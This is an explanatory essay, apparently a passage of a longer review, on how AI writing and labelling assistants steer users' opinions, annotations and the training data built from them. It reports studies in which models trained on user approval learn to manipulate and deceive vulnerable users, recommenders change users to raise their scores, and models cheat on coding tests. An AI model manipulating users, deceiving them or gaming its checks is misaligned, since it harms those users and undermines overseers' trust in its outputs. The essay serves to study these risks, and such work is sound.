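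Few people noticed the bias in the suggestions or the change in their own views. Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The two answers aren't fully independent, because an argument that has just convinced someone tends to look reasonable to her. Balance is also hard to judge from one suggestion at a time. A participant who typed "In my view" in an essay on the death penalty might see a completion saying that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many fair-minded people would say the same, and the suggestions were biased because they offered nothing from the other side.

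The experiments show that a slanted assistant can change opinions, but not that ordinary assistants do, because the researchers supplied the slant. They also measured opinions soon after participants finished writing, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts for months or grows with repeated use.

### How a suggestion gets into the writing

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may work out what they think from what they have written, or the AI's arguments may be fresher in their minds. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

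In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the writing itself. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately replayed each session on screen, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking.

The suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, which is when a writer is usually working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer who began typing faster to keep the suggestions from appearing, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The interruption also led the writer to ask whether she agreed with the suggested sentence, which was an easier question than what she thought about social media.

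Several people accepted text that they would not have written, as long as it didn't contradict their views. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, harassment and mental health because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Two participants came to trust the assistant enough to press tab to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them.

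Writers then made the accepted text their own. They swapped "however" for "but", cut words, and added examples from their own lives, while usually keeping the underlying point. The finished argument might mention the writer's friends and her job, which would make it hard for her to remember that the point had come from the software.

Suggestions could still influence people who rejected them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's rosy view wrote counterarguments, so it had helped determine what they wrote about even though it did not persuade them. One of them had clearly noticed that the suggestions were skewed. Another participant denied being influenced, explaining, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." That participant could reject suggestions but had no control over which ones appeared.

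Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. The researchers estimate that these participants spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay. It raised the odds that the topic appeared in words the writers typed themselves by a factor of 1.65. If 20 per cent of people would have brought up loneliness without a suggestion, seeing one would raise that to about 50 per cent by the first measure and about 29 per cent by the second.

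Some of this link must come from writers influencing the assistant, because it continued from what they had typed, and someone who started on loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. The random assignment of assistants gives better evidence that the assistant influenced writers. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone did, and those with the positive one devoted more to global connections. The language model was an early one, and its suggestions were more frequent and more opinionated than those most people get at work. A tool that commented on finished paragraphs would interrupt writers much less.

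### Why warnings did not help

In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some participants read before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it right after. Neither message reduced the shift. Naaman said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The researchers had expected the warnings to work, since similar ones have worked against misinformation. But people can drop a false claim once someone exposes it, and many of these suggestions were not false; the bias was in which arguments the program supplied. A warned writer who reads a sound argument against the death penalty has no reason to discard it just because it came from a biased program. To correct for the bias, she would have to think of the arguments the program left out, which the warning doesn't identify.

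A warning also doesn't show her how far her view has moved. If she would have answered 3 on the survey and now feels like answering 3.5, nothing marks the extra half point as coming from the software, and she has no earlier answer to compare it with unless she wrote one down. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

This result fits poorly with the idea that influence harms people by being hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account like any other fact. The warned participants knew about the attempt but moved just as far. However, Susser and colleagues add that a bare notice is not enough, because a person also needs to understand who is influencing her, how and why. The experiment supports that qualification more than the general claim.

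Expertise may not help people notice that they are being steered. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong, which a specialist ought to be good at, from noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has shifted. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

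Estate agents valuing a house are quite different from clinicians writing a rubric, and Requarth points out that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking changes without their noticing. A kidney specialist would very likely reject a suggestion of naproxen, but she might be no better than anyone else at noticing that she had stopped writing about doses.

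### Drafts that writers approved

Ordinary writing assistants can change how a person comes across, even when no researcher has given them a political slant. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 1,501 British adults and gave each three political propositions. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from one of those three inputs. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between that paragraph and their own.

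Writers edited the AI's paragraph 23 per cent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and their own in about 16 per cent.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. Röttger and colleagues left out cases where writers had preferred their own version, so the results describe text that people might really have sent. Readers perceived the writers differently on all 29 measures. With almost three million ratings, even some tiny differences were statistically significant, such as a drop of 0.7 points out of 100 in how much fear a paragraph expressed. Other differences were large. Writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, and readers also took them to be better educated and richer.

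The researchers separately asked writers how acceptable they would find various such effects, on a scale where 0 meant they strongly disagreed with allowing them and 50 meant they had mixed feelings.

| How the AI version made the writer's text or opinion seem | Change in readers' ratings, out of 100 | Writers' average acceptance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
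| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Politically more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Changes were largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, averaging a little over 10 points across the measures that used a 100-point scale. They fell to about 5 or 6 points when the model had the writer's full paragraph, so starting from finished work reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it.

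In a second study, with 669 new writers, the researchers tested whether writers gave these approvals because they did not know what AI does to their prose. Most of the writers saw a pop-up message, before editing and again before choosing, that described effects people dislike, effects they like, or both. One message read "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". None of the messages significantly changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Writers who saw no message edited it 23.1 per cent of the time and preferred it 57.8 per cent of the time.

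Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions probably doesn't explain the preference for AI text. That seems right for ignorance of the general tendency, though each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect. But a writer who knows that AI tends to make people sound more extreme can't tell from that alone whether a particular paragraph does this to her. A gap of 4.5 points in the average reader's impression would be very hard for her to spot in a hundred words of her own. Some writers may have missed the change, and others may have noticed it and decided that the clarity was worth it. In a later study, the drafts that a modified system had selected for being less extreme were also less popular, which suggests that this trade-off explains at least part of the preference.

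The participants also had nothing riding on the text. Someone writing to her employer or her member of parliament might well edit more.

People do notice some changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model as much or as little as they liked. Those who relied on it heavily were significantly more likely to report that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Heavy use was also associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. People with no firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them, so the model may not have caused all of that increase. The increase does not contradict the more extreme paragraphs in the British study, because the model there had the writer's position to work from.

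A change of meaning can be harder to notice than a loss of voice because it may involve only a few words. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave language models student essays from 2021 to revise, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", so a writer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the change.

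### When the answer itself changes

People may also miss steering when they only have to pick between two AI answers, rather than write an essay. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their pick was changed afterwards. The experiment borrows from research on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, were given the other photograph, and often explained why they had chosen it.

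Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, they were shown the chosen answer on a new page and asked to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." It did not show the other answer or any label that would have revealed the swap.

Participants said that something was wrong in only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

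The 91 per cent figure overstates how oblivious people were. Wu also had language models sort the justifications by content, with some human checking.

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit statement that this was the wrong answer | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
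| Only general remarks, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |

In about a third of the swaps, people defended their real choice while looking at the wrong text, so they had kept some memory of it even if they didn't object. Only a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the content of the swapped answer. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swapping, and nine people who had reported no swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed it was a glitch or felt it wasn't their place to complain.

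Many of the choices probably also reflected weak preferences. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and someone with hardly any preference has little to remember. Annotators would be more likely to notice a swap if both answers stayed on screen.

If a fault or a deliberate change reversed an annotator's label, and she had doubts but didn't tell the company collecting the labels, a reward model would still learn from the reversed label.

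In Wu's experiment, the participant chose freely, and the page then misreported her choice. Advice is different because it reaches a person before she decides, or invites her to reconsider, and she can refuse it. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their answers is a poor way to check that the record is right, but it does not measure how often they would follow a bad suggestion.

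The result is relevant to tools that edit a person's work directly. If software replaced the clinician's sentence about kidneys with one about ibuprofen and asked her a moment later to explain "your criterion", she might sensibly explain a sentence she never wrote, and her explanation could then affect what she thinks. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices between faces followed the swap, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

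### If the writer endorses the result

Suppose a writer reads the finished text and says it expresses her view, perhaps better than she could have. Her approval might settle whether anyone should mind if a tool changed the text, but it doesn't show whether one did, since people can approve of a change without knowing it happened.

There is a good case that the AI helps people say what they mean. The British writers had already written their own paragraphs when they chose between those and the AI's, so they weren't simply saving themselves work. In 52 per cent of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better. That is about a third of all cases, including those where they preferred their own paragraph or had no preference, but it is still a lot of people saying the tool had helped them. Good editors give the same help, and few authors feel steered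 by them.

The writers' objections to sounding extreme are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers asked about each effect separately and in general terms. Someone who dislikes sounding more extreme but likes sounding clearer can sensibly accept a paragraph that does both. Even Susser and colleagues, who worry a great deal about hidden influence, require only that a person could in principle reflect on her reasons and endorse them, not that she examine every choice. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim.

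But the writers approved a paragraph without knowing what readers would infer from it, which is a reason to discount their approval. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. A text can therefore feel more faithful to its author while misleading readers about her, and if she wants other people to know what she thinks, it fails by her own standard.

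The tool may also have changed the views of the person approving the text. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted. A participant whose view of the death penalty has moved by half a point will naturally find that the essay matches it, so her agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the essay expresses what she thought before she used the tool.

Susser and colleagues also argue that hidden influence harms the process of deciding even when it improves the result, because it leaves a person unable to understand why she acts as she does. They compare it to losing a bad habit overnight, which would leave a person glad but also puzzled and suspicious. This argument is persuasive for important life decisions but much less so for the placement of a comma, and most advice on wording falls somewhere in between.

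On balance, a writer's approval should count for a lot if it covers the particular change, but for little if it covers only the finished text. The clinician who accepts "The answer tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen" because it is clearer has approved its clarity. If a colleague points out that the new version would pass an answer recommending naproxen, and she still prefers it, then she has noticed the change and the decision is hers. If she is alarmed, her first approval did not cover the change in meaning. Most approvals in these studies were like her first one, because nobody showed the writers how readers' impressions of them would change.

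Even a fully informed endorsement covers only the person who gives it. A clinician's satisfaction with her criterion does not help a patient who takes naproxen on the model's advice. Some effects are also visible only when many people's work is compared. Readers' impressions of the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than their impressions of the human ones on 22 of the 29 measures, although most of the writers were content with their own paragraphs. Forty clinicians could each compare two versions of a criterion and honestly prefer the tool's, yet as a group lose the unusual concerns that only one or two of them used to raise.

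## When shaped work trains or judges the system that shaped it

The company trains its medical model on the clinicians' criteria, and may also use them as examples of good writing when it builds the next version of the advisory tool. Many labelling projects contain a similar loop. A model suggests labels, annotators accept or correct them, and developers treat the results as "ground truth", the correct answers for training or scoring a model. If they score the model that suggested the labels, they are partly comparing it with itself.

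When annotators defer to a model's suggestions, their agreement with it rises even though the model has not improved. Suppose an annotator working alone would agree with the model on 60 of 100 items. If she sees its suggestions and accepts half of the other 40, they will agree on 80. She may have corrected 20 of her own mistakes, copied 20 of the model's, or done some of each, and the agreement figure would be the same.

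### Annotators who saw the model's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using 410 online workers who made more than 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three marked it.

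A control group worked without help. Everyone else saw themes suggested by GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain list, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or themes already highlighted on the answer form.

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they did about as well as the control group on questions that checked their understanding.

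| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also gave | 40% | 81–87%, depending on the form |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also gave | 8% | 38% with highlighted themes |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, with the annotators' labels as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 with the plain list |
| Excerpts marked "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 with the plain list |

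The F1 score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the ground truth, and recall is the share of the ground truth that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. The theme in the table's last row shows how the score can rise without any change in the model. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave this label to 18 excerpts. Unassisted annotators gave it to four, all among those 18, so precision was 22 per cent, recall 100 per cent and F1 0.36. Annotators who saw the suggestions gave it to 19 excerpts, 15 of them among the same 18, so precision was 83 per cent, recall 79 per cent and F1 0.81.

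These labels would also have led to a different conclusion about why New Yorkers got vaccinated. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest personal motivation to the joint second most common.

The results were similar with Llama 3.1, whose F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Scores tended to rise most where GPT-4 and the unassisted annotators had disagreed most. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education but did not change on a theme where it was already 0.81.

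The model may sometimes have been right. Someone looking for 20 themes will overlook a few, and the unassisted annotators did not agree very well. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a project to label what texts reveal about their speakers, reports that a language model caught some clues annotators had missed, such as a remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. But Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not tell corrections from copied mistakes. GPT-4 would have scored 0.79 either way, so the score is not evidence of its quality.

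Agreement among the annotators becomes less informative too. Researchers usually take it as a sign that labels are reliable, because several people reached the same answer separately. If all five follow the same suggestion, their agreement doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

The two models are old, and people would be right to agree with a stronger one more often. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than the online workers, who had no particular knowledge of these communities, but this is hard to establish from ordinary records. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a tool that drafts assessments of clinical trials for experts to correct. The tool can count their corrections, but it cannot show whether the draft influenced the answers they left unchanged.

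### Training on labels that are partly wrong

A developer who trains a model on labels needs to know how many labeling errors the model can tolerate. Wu, whose annotators often failed to notice swapped answers, also studied how reversing some of the training labels affects a reward model.

Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models on the result. One had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the other had 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels and measured the strength of the signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved that gap in the smaller model, while it took 32.6 per cent to halve it in the larger one.

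The usual accuracy test hardly registered the damage. It measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score.

| Labels reversed | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, down to chance |

Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should score 2.2 points higher. If someone reverses 30 per cent of the labels at random, A still wins 66 per cent of the comparisons, but its lead shrinks to about 0.7. The accuracy test counts the pair as correct in both cases, although the gap has shrunk by more than two thirds.

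Irrelevant features affect scores more when the signal is weak. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them reversed.

Wu also tested how well the damaged models could choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The picks got worse as the damage increased, and at 50 per cent they were no better than random choices. But the scores each damaged model gave its own picks rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

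Errors on close calls did the most harm. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the signal in both models, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls. Perhaps many pairs teach the obvious distinctions, so the correct ones can make up for some errors, while only a few teach any particular fine distinction. Advice probably also has the most influence on close calls, because an annotator with no strong view has little reason to reject a suggestion.

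Commercial reward models are much larger than these and may tolerate more errors, as the larger of Wu's two did. But the original labels already contained errors, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent by Wu's estimate, before any were reversed.

Random errors are also a mild test because they partly cancel out, while errors from one tool's suggestions tend to be biased in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that unreliable labels can be biased in one direction even without a tool. When they removed the annotators who answered least consistently, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

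Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose annotators compare two equally good answers, and 55 per cent of the time they pick the one that agrees with what the user already believes. A reward model that reproduces their choices will score that answer slightly higher. If the chatbot is then trained to give whichever answer scores higher, it will give that answer nearly every time.

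Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism formally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To a first approximation, training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's belief if answers that endorse it receive a higher reward on average. In computational experiments, they often found such a difference in reward. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making endorsement more likely.

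### How people pick up the bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers labelled groups "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

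New participants then worked with the network. In each round they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had said "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. Once they began, "more sad" made up an average of 56 per cent of their initial answers, reaching 61 per cent in the last block of rounds. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned to see the faces as the network did and were not simply copying it.

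When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. This was partly because people changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. The network's bias was also stronger to begin with.

The network had exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, with 3 per cent switched to "more sad", it leaned towards that answer by 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures do not help to predict the labels, the best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. Subjective labels are noisy in much the same way, so a network may exaggerate a small bias among annotators more on subjective tasks than on tasks with clear answers.

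The same process can improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, although they answered before seeing its estimate. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them about equally.

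The researchers also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. Participants who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of the loop and did not train a second network on the new participants' answers to see whether the bias kept growing. People can also correct themselves. The first group said "more sad" 57 per cent of the time at the start and 52 per cent later. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines the longer run, using simulations and a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In the conversations, the variety of concepts fell around the time new model versions came out. This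 partly supports the idea of a continuing loop, but the timing alone does not show that the models caused the fall.

### Retraining that settles in the wrong place

Developers usually retrain a model when their data changes, but this can go wrong when the model caused the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes a default more likely.

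Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is in use. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on an item *Z*, and E is the average over items. Each round of retraining picks the settings that would have done best on the data from the previous round:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

Retraining stops changing anything when it reaches a fixed point, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable:

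θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

A stable model is the best one for the data that results from its own use, but another model might lead to better data and do better overall. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can even be the worst one possible.

Their formula can be applied to an invented version of the clinicians' tool. Let θ be how much detail the tool is built to handle in a criterion, from 0 (none) to 1 (a great deal). Clinicians learn how much detail the tool can use and supply three quarters of that amount, so they supply *z* = 0.75θ. Handling detail is worth θ × *z* to the company and costs θ² ÷ 2. For any fixed *z*, the company's net value is highest when θ equals *z*, so retraining sets θ to *z*.

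| Round | Detail the tool handles (θ) | Detail clinicians supply (*z*) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.044 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round looks like a sensible improvement. After round 1, the data show clinicians supplying 0.75, so cutting θ from 1 to 0.75 should raise the net value from 0.250 to 0.281. But the clinicians respond by writing less detail, and the value falls to 0.141. Repeated retraining takes the company from the best setting to the worst, where the tool handles no detail, the clinicians supply none, and the data therefore show no benefit from handling any.

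Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and people react weakly enough to the model. In this example, the reaction has to be below 1 to meet that second condition, but the stable point is the worst possible whenever the reaction is above 0.5. The reaction here is 0.75, so retraining settles at the worst possible point. When the conditions do not hold, retraining may never settle, as two reviews of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), note.

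Miller and colleagues designed the example to be extreme. In many other cases the stable model is close to the best one, and it is exactly the best if people do not react. But data collected under one model generally do not show how people would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data contain no evidence against it.

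They also split the loss of a new model into two parts:

total loss = loss on today's data + (loss on the data the new model brings about − loss on today's data).

A developer can reduce the first part by learning to predict people better, and the part in brackets by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. In the annotation experiment, GPT-4's labels were the same with and without assistance, so its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 entirely because of steering.

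Choosing the model with the lowest total loss would avoid bad stable points, but it can reward steering the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds move towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads 75 per cent of the time, which matches the true odds. The model with the lowest total loss predicts 83 per cent when the true figure is 77 per cent. Exaggerating lowers the loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

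### When a tool gains by changing its users

The company could train its advisory tool to maximise the share of suggestions that clinicians accept, or the share of criteria that the grader applies without trouble. Either measure would rise if the suggestions got better or if the clinicians changed. A clinician who has stopped thinking about doses will not object to a suggestion that leaves them out, and her criteria will be easier for the grader to apply.

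Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender system can likewise improve its score by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that the system can learn to act on through training. A system trained in the ordinary way, only to reduce immediate errors, may never learn that changing its users would improve its score later.

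A small change in the training method can be enough to make a program influence its data so that later predictions are easier. In one test, a program had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so zero was the right prediction for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less in the next round and became easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not use this trick. When the researchers instead trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often used it, although the measure of success was the same. The selection step compared results after many rounds, so it favoured programs that had made the later rounds easier.

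A company does something similar if it runs several versions of a tool for a month and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from changes it had caused earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences a system should serve if it can change them. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate seeing one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he rates each one after that at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. Over ten rounds, a system that shows him a conspiracy theory every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings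 as he gives them will convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule can keep other people from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot that followed a user's initial preferences might go on encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and find that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

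The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the influence is bad. Someone who hates the first week of piano lessons and then loves playing could give the same ratings. A tool that teaches a clinician to write more specific criteria also changes her, and she may be glad of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, rather than banning all influence. In education, a human tutor is a possible standard of comparison. Such limits would catch large or sudden shifts, but even a small shift can matter if it concerns which painkillers a patient should avoid.

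Language models can learn to exploit the incentive. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

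Records of what users choose may not reveal the problem either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that a user with a fixed bias can make exactly the same choices as an unbiased user in a different situation. Suppose a tool's suggestions help half the time, and a clinician recognises every success but mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes. The tool seems to her to work 60 per cent of the time, so she will use it as an unbiased clinician would use a tool that did. A developer who sees only their choices cannot tell whether the tool works 60 per cent of the time or works less often and some of its failures go unnoticed.

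In one kind of confirmation bias, people discount failures more the surer they are. Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can identify this bias by deliberately making an option fail and seeing who sticks with it. It is an open question whether choices alone could reveal the bias.

All this work on incentives relies on proofs, toy problems and simulated users. It shows that a tool trained on whether people accept its output can learn to change those people, but not how often workplace tools have done so.

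### Errors that survive review

Human review catches many mistakes, but it changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose a set of outputs contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors but only one of the subtle ones. Ten errors remain, nine of them subtle. The first review caught half of the errors, but a second review that caught each kind at the same rate would catch, on average, fewer than two of the remaining ten.

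Training on reviewers' approval goes further, because it teaches the model to stop making the errors reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do safety research. One plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have each generation of AI systems help show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no system is trying to sabotage the work, because the remaining errors would be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

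The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the work includes important tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Second, developers train the systems on human approval for those tasks, or on something that shares its flaws. Third, nobody can safely find the errors by using the result and seeing what goes wrong.

The first two assumptions are plausible for much labelling and rubric writing. The third is often false outside safety research. A programmer can run the tests, and a translator's readers can complain, so errors that a reviewer misses may still be found later. The paper's main claim is also a prediction, and its examples of misbehaviour in current models, such as cheating on impossible coding tests, are necessarily ones that somebody detected.

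Bowkis and colleagues add that AI-generated evidence may be less independent than it looks. Ten studies that rest on the same mistaken assumption do not provide ten separate reasons to believe a system is safe. The same is true of the judgments of forty clinicians who have all used the same tool. If they all overlook naproxen, nothing in training would discourage the medical model from recommending it. The mistake might eventually show up in patients' records, but only after some patients had taken the drug.

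## Detecting steering that people do not report

Suppose that after a year the forty clinicians accept 85 per cent of the tool's suggestions, and nearly all of them tell the company that the tool has not affected their judgement. The company still doesn't know whether it has changed what they write.

A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that people follow it blindly. A low rate doesn't rule out steering, because a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants treated simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with different kinds of AI advice. Those who saw a recommended treatment were more likely than the others to say that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them doubt their own. Someone who starts from the AI's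 plan and then changes most of it may look in the software's records like someone who rejected it.

Those records also don't show when a person answered only because a tool gave advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice had this effect even when it was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. A clinician who would have left a question to a kidney specialist may write a criterion because the tool offered her a draft. If she rewrites the draft completely, the company counts it as a rejection, even though the draft led her to answer.

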